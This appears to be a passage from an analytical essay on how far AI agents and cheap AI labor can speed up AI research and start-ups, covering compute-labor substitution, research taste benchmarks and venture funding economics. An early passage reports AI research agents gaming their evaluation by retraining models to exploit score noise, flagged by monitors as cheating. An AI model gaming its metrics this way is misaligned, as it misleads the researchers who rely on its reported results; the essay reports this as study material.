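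How large the agents' advantage looks also depends on the comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers closed an average of 20%. However, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

This result is consistent with the apple-picking model, which predicts that agents will be ahead early on. Eight hours is much less than the week or month that Cunningham and Shetty think an agent can match. Agents would challenge the model more strongly if they beat a team of people who had months to experiment.

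Another finding fits the model less well. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. If human work puts agents in a better starting position, the experts' ideas should have helped. However, all 60 runs also had the survey of published research, which represents far more human work than one day's idea. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was only one run, but it suggests that the agents depended on earlier human research even when they didn't need fresh advice. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique.

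The agents also deliberately exploited noise. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had retrained the same model hoping for a better score. One of these repeats reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

For all ten faults, the chosen methods made the models worse at following instructions, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The test of general abilities missed this because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

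### How fast the limit rises

If agents run out of improvements after a week but a much better model arrives every few months, the limit may not matter much. In the earlier example, a new model that raises $L$ from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the share of improvements beyond the agents' reach. Without a new model, people would have to do 0.69 units of work to halve what is left. So the limit matters little if new models halve the unreachable share much faster than people can do that much work.

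The speedrun results suggest that agents are improving fast. Under the same rules, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%, while Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% and Opus 5 closed 54%. Because the scale ends at the human record, these figures can't show how quickly agents are approaching improvements that people haven't found.

Agents could also raise the limit themselves by improving the next generation of models. In Cunningham and Shetty's version, growth becomes explosive if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them improve the next generation by more than one doubling. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain to be found, which nobody knows.

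In an early example of a weaker model working on a stronger one, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours, and the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 used the same audit to choose the best set, so its score is probably somewhat too high.

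Better models still need a quick and reliable metric. Karpathy expects swarms of agents to be able to improve any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", which excludes a lot of research. Chen and colleagues note that some safety problems have no benchmark yet, and that others may show up only when a model works for days, so agents could test far fewer ideas. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to have similar trouble with pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, because finding out whether a change will work at full scale is expensive.

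## Frontier AI research: few large experiments and the choice among them

Karpathy's agent could try 700 changes because each trial cost about 25 cents. A training run for a leading company's next large model can cost millions of dollars, and a bad choice of method can waste all of it. A company can afford only a few such runs, so somebody has to choose carefully which ideas go into them.

### Fast engineers or good judgment

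In January 2025, participants in an online forum argued about how far cheap AI labor could speed up this kind of research. An optimist, who had in mind AI systems that were good engineers but had little research taste, wrote that it could be enough for AI to do "a bunch of relatively more banal things extremely fast and cheap". On this view, engineering is most of the work. People with relevant experience had told the optimist that plenty of researchers have adequate taste and that fast execution matters at least as much. AI companies seemed to want good engineers about as much as they wanted research scientists. Besides adding more experiments to run, engineers can redesign experiments to need less computing power.

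A skeptic replied that progress comes mostly from picking the right method and applying it to a big enough model. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and some that work on large models do nothing for small ones, so ten times as many small experiments wouldn't bring ten times the progress. Combining methods is also difficult, because one improvement might need the model's internal data in a particular format while another gets its speed from storing the same data differently. Working around such a conflict takes someone who knows the whole system.

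The skeptic also thought that companies already kept all their chips busy around the clock, so AI engineers would have no spare chips for extra experiments and would use up some of the computing power themselves. If a shortage of engineers had been holding companies back, they could have hired more. The skeptic expected perhaps a twofold speedup at most.

The optimist estimated that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each active a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, roughly what a company might pay one employee. Another participant calculated that spending the same amount on chips for the copies' experiments would give each copy about one GPU. They then disagreed about whether many unreliable researchers with one GPU each would achieve more than a few excellent ones who could use tens of thousands of GPUs for months. The optimist expected companies to spend at least five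 times as much on experiments as on the AI workers. At $2 an hour, 2,000 GPUs for one researcher cost $35 million a year. Even a $1 million salary would add less than 3% to that bill, so a free researcher would save the company very little.

Since then, the evidence on engineering has favored the optimist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks both multiples overstate the gain. It also argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI can increasingly do. But it adds that progress depends mostly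 on how many experiments a company can run and how fast, which is determined by computing power as well as labor.

### What labor can do with a fixed amount of computing power

Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, and 5% of experiments lead to a useful improvement. It will find about five improvements. If better taste in choosing experiments raised that share to 15%, it would find about 15. Having ten times as many researchers run the same 100 experiments would not increase the number.

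Extra labor helps only if it changes the experiments. It could make them smaller, less often faulty, or better designed:

$$\text{useful results} = \frac{C}{c} \times (1-b) \times u.$$

Here $C$ is the total computing power, $c$ is the amount each experiment uses, $b$ is the share of experiments that bugs ruin, and $u$ is the share of the remaining experiments that are useful. If bugs ruin a fifth of experiments, removing all the bugs yields 25% more useful results. Using a third less computing power per experiment yields 50% more, as does raising $u$ by half through better design. Together the three changes multiply the number of useful results by 2.8, almost as much as tripling $u$ would.

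AI has become much better at making experiments run faster, at least on one narrow test. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and code that a company has already tuned for years would have much less room for improvement.

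In March 2024 interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies estimated the value of all three changes. They imagined that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each employee. This would provide 900 times as much labor, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The first three columns of the table show the speedups they expected in the experimental part of a project, and the last shows the speedup they expected in AI progress as a whole over periods of five years or more.

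| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | less than removing bugs | more than removing bugs | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively" | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 5 to 10 times |

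Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit. An overall speedup of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labor means each doubling of labor speeds up progress by only 7 to 36%. But even at the lowest estimate, ten years of progress would take five.

The answers are rough guesses from people the interviewers already knew, and they are sometimes inconsistent. Researcher 5's three speedups multiply to less than 1.5, so most of the expected 5- to 10-fold gain must come from elsewhere. Several researchers also disagreed about how much better experiment design could help. One thought that competent researchers already choose experiments almost as well as anyone could, because noisy results limit further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better could help enormously.

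### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Four of the five researchers seemed to expect more from smaller experiments than from the other two changes. According to Forethought, the time needed to write the code usually limits small experiments, so cheap programmers would allow many more of them. The gain depends on how well results on small models predict results on large ones. Drug companies have the same problem of predictive validity with their screens.

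Suppose a company can afford ten full-scale experiments, each of which measures the value of one idea exactly. A small experiment costs a hundredth as much, and its results have a correlation of 0.4 with the full-scale ones. If the ideas' values follow a normal distribution, the company can expect the following:

| Use of the budget | Expected value of the chosen idea, in standard deviations above average |
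|---|---|
| 10 full-scale experiments | 1.54 |
| 1,000 small experiments | 1.30 |
| 500 small experiments, then the best 5 ideas at full scale | 2.1 |

Small experiments alone do worse than large ones, but combining the two does much better than either. The combination beats ten full-scale experiments whenever the correlation is above about 0.15. This is a good argument for the optimist, because testing 500 ideas takes far more programming than testing ten. But AI companies already run small experiments before large ones, so cheap labor would only let them test more ideas.

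A more serious problem is that the average correlation may hide the cases that matter most, because some methods work only on models that are already capable. One of Forethought's researchers doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, would have improved GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. The skeptic in the 2025 exchange gave the similar example of teaching a model to reason by rewarding it for correct answers. A model as weak as GPT-2 would almost never solve a hard problem, so there would be nothing to reward, and anyone who tested the idea on small models would have rejected it.

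Another participant objected that newer methods generally performed better at both scales in studies that tested old and new methods with large and small amounts of computing. The skeptic accepted that this might be true but suspected that the advantage was much smaller on small models, which would make it hard to tell important improvements from minor ones.

Karpathy's changes carried over, but only to a model with twice as many layers. Anthropic describes a case from April 2026 that transferred less well, in which Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, but their result did not transfer cleanly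 to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Estimates from company spending

If companies can easily replace computing power with labor, they should use more computing power per worker when it gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this idea to estimate how well one can stand in for the other. They define research effort as

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

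where $K$ is the computing power for research, $L$ is labor and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power. The important number is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling when only labor grows.

The difference is enormous for a large increase in labor. If the two inputs start equal and have equal weight, 900 times as much labor has this effect:

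| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 300 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 0.89 | 15 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

If progress rose in proportion to effort, Forethought's range of 2 to 20 times would match an elasticity between 0.5 and a little under 1. Whitfill and Wu allow for progress to rise more slowly than effort.

The estimate of $\sigma$ is based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimizes its costs will raise computing power per worker by $\sigma$% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which makes labor a very good substitute for computing power.

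Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which only experiments close to the size of the company's largest models count. Computing power got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

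Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they calculated computing prices in another way.

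Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters greatly for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software and the improved systems do research even faster. With computing power fixed and $\sigma$ below 1, an explosion occurs in Whitfill and Wu's model only if improvements get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible. Later models haven't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of computing power for experiments among several that could weaken the feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out this shortage and says its model therefore can't show when it would prevent an explosion.

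### A company with one week to work

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a forum post from 2025, approaches the question by imagining less labor instead of more. It compares three companies that use the same total amount of computing power over very different periods:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
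| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median | today's mix | the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp's staff have only a week to decide how to use 500 million chips, and most people would expect them to waste a lot of that computing power. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of progress. If having less labor slows progress that much, having more should speed it up by about as much, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The post's best guess is 20 times.

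The weak point is the assumption that the two steps are alike. The post's own example is a wheat farm, which would produce far less with a hundredth of its water but not much more with a hundred times as much. Likewise, in Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labor to a tenth reduces research effort to 18% of its original level, while multiplying labor by ten raises it only to 1.8 times that level. The two steps are symmetrical only if the elasticity is 1.

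The post replies that computing power for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without becoming useless for lack of people, so today's balance between labor and computing power is probably not special. A commenter objected that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models did not grow that much, because the models grew too. The same distinction separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The post's author suggested that a company with abundant AI labor could settle for smaller models and run many experiments at that size. Training with a thousandth of the computing power would give up a little over four years of improvements in methods, which the company might recover quickly if its research had become 20 times as fast.

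Another commenter pointed out that today's research practices suit today's mix of people and chips. A company that had always been short of labor would have automated more of its work, so it would waste less than SlowCorp does. If so, the thought experiment exaggerates how much a shortage of labor hurts, and therefore how much abundant labor would help.

### Limits to parallel research

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let a company do all its research at once. Suppose each round of a project takes one week of design and programming, then two weeks of training, and depends on the previous round's results. If AI does the design and programming instantly, a round takes two weeks instead of three, and the project goes only 1.5 times as fast. The company could avoid the wait by running every possible next experiment in advance, but that is expensive. If each result determines which of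 ten experiments should come next, running three rounds at once takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 runs instead of three.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds limits like these into a model of economic growth. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that standard models assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. He thinks this can't be right. A robot factory wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers arrived, because they would have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds.

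In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the smaller of two quantities. One is the total amount of research labor and equipment. The other is the amount that people or AIs can use at the same time with current tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and putting the results together. He calls these tools "parallelization technology", and his example is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast these tools improve:

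- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard prediction of an explosion holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, progress explodes later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

The model doesn't show which case is realistic, because hardly anyone has measured how quickly such tools improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

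AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because copies of one model can share code and records without training. But those copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A commenter on the slow corporations post worried that a thousand groups of AI researchers might find the same 20 insights 50 times each.

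### Measurements of research taste

If AI systems acquire good research taste, the limit on how many experiments a company can afford matters less, and search no longer has to substitute for judgment. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a good problem) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results).

Anthropic has tested mainly the tactical kind. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a detour that held up the investigation. It gave various models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

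These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. Assuming Mythos Preview also won 20% of those, it would beat researchers overall only if they chose badly more than two thirds of the time. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out. The comparison is better evidence of improvement from one model to the next, because every model faced the same decisions.

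Models show much less sign of strategic taste. *TastyBench* took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly other papers cited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read descriptions of the ideas without the results and picked the more promising one in each pair. Their rankings correlated little with the citation ranking. But no human took the test, and experts might have done just as badly. Peer reviewers can tell weak papers from average ones, but their scores are poor at separating good from great. Citations are also a doubtful proxy for value, since famous authors and large computing budgets attract them too.

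In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton compared models' judgments of research proposals with those of experts. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently rated one much higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with that choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and every other model's result was within the range that guessing could produce.

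Choosing between proposals at these rates of agreement would improve research output modestly. Suppose 5% of proposals are useful, and that when only one proposal in a pair is useful, the experts and the model pick it as often as their rates of agreement. Choosing from random pairs would then raise the useful share from 5% to 6.0% with Fable 5 and to 7.6% with an expert. Choosing from a longer list would help more.

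The experts agreed only when the choice was clear. Before the discussions, and counting preferences at every level of confidence, other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This could mean that most of the proposals were about equally good, or that experts are worse at judging proposals than they think. It's unclear which explanation is right, because nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which worked.

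*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies of whole research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they fit the other evidence that AI has so far improved faster at carrying out research than at judging it.

### How researchers acquire taste

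Taste can be understood as a learned sense of how much an experiment is likely to reveal, and it comes largely from running experiments. People develop it within a particular field, and an expert who switches fields usually needs time before contributing much. Taste also goes out of date, especially in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

Reading helps less than practice, because researchers write down only part of what they notice. AI developers can still begin to train a model's judgment on records of past research. One training set contains 700,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper received many more citations than the other. A model trained on these pairs can learn what researchers cite, but it may not learn which experiments fail, because researchers seldom publish failures.

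A scientist may run a few thousand experiments in a career, while many copies of an AI model could eventually run millions and share everything they observed. Running that many trials might help AI systems develop research judgment as well as make up for its absence, much as AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions from 44 million games.

AlphaZero practiced on the same game it later had to win. AI companies, however, run few experiments at the largest scale, and all copies of a model would have to learn from those few. The copies could practice without limit on small models, but the judgment they develop that way won't transfer well to large experiments if small models are a poor guide to large ones.

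## Start-ups: many small ventures in place of one long plan

A founder usually gets even fewer attempts at building a business than an AI company gets at its largest training runs. Each attempt can take most of a decade, and Barak and Edelman used company strategy as their example of work that nobody can assess until its results are in. But an investor can give dozens of founders a little money at once, then give more only to those who do well. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, have worked this way for decades.

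### Paying for information in stages

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) give an example in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The average return is $100, so nobody should fund it. Now suppose an early test gives good news one time in ten. After good news the project has a 10% chance of success, and after bad news it has none. An investor who waits for good news before paying the $110 can then expect a profit of $1,000 − $110 = $890. The test is therefore worth up to a tenth of that, or $89, even though it doesn't improve the project.

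All of that value comes from being able to stop, and it depends on how much the test reveals. If a good result raised the chance of success to only 5%, the test would be worth at most $39.

A start-up's first round of funding might pay for a prototype, and the second for finding out whether anyone will buy the product. If the results are bad, investors can refuse to fund the next round. Kerr and colleagues note that large corporations often struggle to end failing projects, partly because the managers in charge worry about their careers, while some of the best venture capital firms abandon projects most often.

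These investors rely on staging because they are bad at predicting which start-ups will succeed. At one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion, the partners scored each start-up when they first invested in it. The correlation between their scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, so they could hardly tell which of their choices would succeed. They may still have been good at turning away hopeless start-ups, since the scores cover only those the firm funded.

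Returns are also very uneven. Kerr and colleagues estimate that about 55% of the American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and those produced about half of all the money returned. If each investment independently had a 6% chance of doing that well, a fund with 12 investments would have a 52% chance of at least one such success, and a fund with 24 would have a 77% chance. A founder with one company would still have a 6% chance, so more trials help the investor much more than the founder.

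### What investors did when starting a company became cheaper

In 2006 Amazon began to rent out computing power and storage, so a web company no longer had to buy enough servers for customers it might never get. It could rent a little and add more as it grew. Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its users' files on Amazon's machines until 2015, when it was big enough to save money by running its own.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, used this change to study how investors respond when trials get cheaper. Renting servers helped web companies a great deal but did little for companies that made drugs or computer chips. Using data on 8,961 start-ups first funded between 2002 and 2010, the researchers compared how investors' behavior changed after 2005 in eight industries that benefited, such as software and online retail, with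 how it changed in the others.

| Outcome | Change in the industries that benefited, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Size of the first investment | 15 to 27% smaller |
| Chance that an investor joined the board | 14 to 21% lower |
| Founders | younger, and less likely to have started a company before |
| Chance of a second investment | lower |
| Chance of failure | higher |
| Rise in value between the first and second investments | 15 to 20% larger |

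The number of start-ups receiving their first funding each year rose from about 375 to over 700 in the industries that benefited from cloud computing, and from about 350 to 450 in the others. Investors call funding many start-ups in this way "spray and pray". After three years, the surviving companies had raised as much money as they would have before cloud computing, so the technology mainly let investors put off the large payments until they knew more.

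A simple model explains why investors started to back riskier companies. Suppose the first round costs $X$ and the second costs $Y$, and that a company that gets through the first round has a probability $q$ of eventually being worth $V$. The first round is worth funding only if the chance of getting through it is at least

$$p_{\min} = \frac{X}{qV - Y}.$$

With $Y$ = $10 million, $q$ = 40% and $V$ = $100 million, a first round of $4 million requires a 13% chance. If the first round costs only $2 million, 6.7% is enough, so a start-up with a 10% chance becomes worth trying.

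The larger rises in value suggest that many of the new investments were long shots rather than ordinary companies of lower quality, because investors revise their opinion of a long shot more when it survives. In the model, a company with a 20% chance of passing the first stage becomes five times as valuable if it passes, and one with a 10% chance becomes ten times as valuable. The results were much the same without companies connected with smartphone apps, or without 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital.

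A second-round valuation is only a later investor's opinion. Ewens and colleagues also found higher final values, relative to the money invested, among companies that were successfully sold or listed on a stock market. Both measures leave out the failures, so they don't show whether investors earned more overall.

This is good evidence that when trials get cheaper, people make more of them and rely less on a founder's record. It also shows where the approach stops working. Other industries got a smaller share of new investments, although investors did not cut their funding. Kerr and colleagues explain that some renewable energy companies have to build a large plant before anyone can tell whether the technology is profitable. A simulator can sometimes help. TerraPower, a nuclear company, used supercomputers to test its reactor design without building a plant.

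Investors also gave less guidance just as they began to fund less experienced founders. Accelerators such as Y Combinator emerged partly to fill this gap. They mentored start-ups in groups, which gave the young companies the experienced judgment they still needed at lower cost.

### Start-ups that test changes on their customers

A start-up can also run many trials itself by A/B testing changes to its website. In *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019) followed 35,918 technology start-ups for more than three years and recorded when they installed A/B testing software, which only about 17% ever did.

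Companies that used the software had 280% more page views than those that didn't, but most of this difference did not come from testing. When Koning and colleagues compared each company with itself before and after adoption, the gain fell to 46%. It fell to 12% when they accounted for other web tools adopted over the same period, and to 8.5% when they accounted for each company's growth trend. The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), instead reports that performance improved by 30 to 100% after a year of use. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. However, companies were not assigned the software at random, so a company might have adopted it just as it hired better managers.

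The 2019 version also found that companies launched 9 to 18% more new products after they adopted testing, and that extreme results became more common. The chance of a week with no page views, which usually means the company has failed, rose by 0.7 percentage points, and the chance of a week with more than 100,000 page views rose by 1.4 points. Younger companies were more likely to fail sooner, and older ones were more likely to grow large.

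Failing sooner can be a benefit. A founder who takes three years to give up on a bad idea can try three ideas in nine years, while one who takes six months can try 18. But testing did not seem to increase page views for the youngest companies, and it may have reduced them, although the decrease could be due to chance. Testing helped most when a company already had a product people wanted.

### Founders who learned to test hypotheses

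Randomized trials give better evidence on how founders should choose what to try. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined four of them, which involved 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. The trainers taught half the founders to work like scientists:

1. Form a theory of the customer's problem and why the product would solve it.
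2. Derive hypotheses that could turn out to be false.
3. Test them rigorously.
4. Use the results to decide whether to continue, change the plan or give up.

These founders abandoned more ideas, and their companies performed better. They were also more likely to make one or two radical changes to what they sold or whom they sold it to, and less likely to make none or more than two. Camuffo and colleagues count the abandoned ideas as a success because the founders could move on to something better. That is plausible, but nobody knows how the abandoned ideas would have done.

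The training combined theory with testing, so the trials can't show exactly how much each contributed. There are two reasons to think theory mattered. The first trial did not compare testing with no testing, because the other founders also learned how to get feedback from the market. The trained founders also changed direction a moderate number of times, which would be odd if only the number of attempts mattered. The training taught founders to look for reasons a plan might fail, so it may have helped partly by making them more skeptical of their own ideas.

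### Ideas that customers cannot yet recognize

Felin, Gambardella, Zenger and colleagues object to the advice that start-ups should just put something in front of customers and follow the response. They argue that quick tests favor ideas customers can already recognize, and that a founder needs a theory to know what is worth testing. Camuffo and colleagues describe the difference as one between "searching for" a solution and "searching through" all the possibilities. A correct theory can save many trials, as in the earlier example of a design with ten switches.

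In 2009 the investor Fred Wilson turned down Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travelers, because his firm couldn't imagine air mattresses on living room floors as the next hotel rooms. Many travelers would probably have rejected it in a survey too. To design a more useful test, the founders needed some idea of who would want to stay in a stranger's home and why.

People who favor testing can cite the same example. Wilson relied on his judgment, not on test results, and watching travelers use a working website would have told him more. Founders also tend to be overconfident and to look for evidence that they are right, so an untested theory may only make them more stubborn.

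Testing can also follow a bold decision. Koning and colleagues quote a LinkedIn engineer who says the company sometimes makes a drastic change that may lower its results at first, then uses tests to improve from the new starting point. But someone there has to choose the drastic change while the early results are still bad. The two sides are closer than they look, since Gambardella worked on both the objection and the trials, and founders in the trials learned to form a theory and then test it.

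### A simulation of shortsighted firms

Albert and Menon (2020), in *Myopic Search and Temporally Distant Goals*, used a simulation to study how much weight a firm should give to a distant goal. Each simulated firm makes 12 yes-or-no choices. For an airline, one might be whether to serve meals and another whether to fly long routes. There are 4,096 combinations, and the computer generates a performance value for each. In the main version the effect of every choice depends on all the others, so the values of neighboring combinations are unrelated, as on Cunningham's random landscape. In each period, a firm does the following:

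1. It finds the best combination within three changes of its current one and, if that is an improvement, makes it the goal.
2. It picks one of the 12 choices at random and considers switching it.
3. It scores its current combination and the new one, and keeps whichever scores higher.

The score of a combination is

$$\text{performance now} + (\text{performance of the goal}) \times (1-m)^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of changes that would still separate the firm from its goal and $m$ measures shortsightedness, from 0 to 1. Firms did best with $m = 0.4$. Firms with no shortsightedness did as badly as those with complete shortsightedness.

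The formula explains this result. If $m$ is 1, a distant goal has no weight, so the firm takes any immediate improvement and soon gets stuck. If $m$ is 0, the goal has full weight at any distance, so the firm has no reason to move closer to it. Suppose the goal has a performance of 0.8 and is three changes away. To get one step closer, a firm with $m = 0.4$ will accept an immediate loss of up to $(0.6^2 - 0.6^3) \times 0.8 = 0.115$. The limit is 0.065 with $m = 0.1$, 0.050 with $m = 0.7$, and zero with $m = 0$.

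The formula is therefore partly responsible for the patient firms' poor result. A real patient manager would still want to reach the goal eventually. The simulation is better evidence for rewarding progress toward a goal than for being shortsighted.

It also shows that firms sometimes have to accept lower performance at first. When Albert and Menon barred changes that lowered immediate performance, firms with $m = 0.4$ did no better than completely shortsighted ones. A search that keeps only immediate improvements, as Karpathy's agent did, could have the same problem.

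Looking further ahead did not help in this version. Firms that could see all 12 changes ahead always knew the best combination, but even at the best level of shortsightedness only 33% of them reached their goal, compared with 61% of those that looked three changes ahead. Looking further ahead worked better when the choices affected each other less, but with few such interactions even completely shortsighted firms reached 97% of the best possible performance, so simple trial and error was nearly enough.

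Unlike a start-up, the simulated firms knew the exact performance of all 298 other combinations within three changes without trying any of them. A real founder would need either foresight or many trials to find a goal that good.

### More software without more customers

AI has made the first version of a software product much cheaper to build, as cloud computing did before it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the work done with AI reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not.

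| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes, with tools that complete lines of code | 40% |
| Code changes, after adding agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Code changes, after adding agents that work on their own | 180% |
| Projects, with all these tools | 50% |
| Releases, with all these tools | 30% |

On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not. MIT Sloan adds that downloads and user reviews did not keep up with the new releases.

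Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. With that estimate and equal weights on AI and human effort, the formula Whitfill and Wu used for AI research implies that unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. The true weights may differ, but an elasticity that low makes human effort very hard to replace.

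Total downloads are an imperfect test of the case for quick trials. Investors hope for a few very large successes, which could take users from older apps without changing the total. New products also need time to find users, and many projects on GitHub were never meant to be businesses. AI coding tools may also help founders try unfamiliar ideas. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI raised their code contributions by only 3.6% but suggests that AI makes programmers more willing to move into new kinds of software.

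Still, each new product has to compete for attention. If there are 30% more apps and total usage stays the same, the average app gets 23% less use, and an A/B test on it takes 30% longer to reach the same precision. Crowding can also cancel some of the benefit of a cheaper start. In the earlier funding example, halving the cost of the first round lowered the minimum chance of success from 13% to 6.7%. If competition also reduced the value of a successful company from $100 million to $75 million, the minimum would rise to 10%.

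Reputation grows slowly too, and a company may have to turn down money to build it. Albert and Menon cite the dating service eHarmony, which rejected 20% of paying customers because it thought they were less serious about long-term relationships. A two-week test of revenue would have favored accepting them. The company had to foresee that its other customers would value the service more without them.

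It also takes years to find out what a company is worth. Two venture capital firms each put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, when other search engines dominated the market and at least one investor had refused even to meet the founders. One of the two, Sequoia, had sold its stake by 2005 for more than $4 billion. If a start-up needs six months to build its first product and another six years to prove its value, an AI that builds the product instantly shortens the wait by only 8%.

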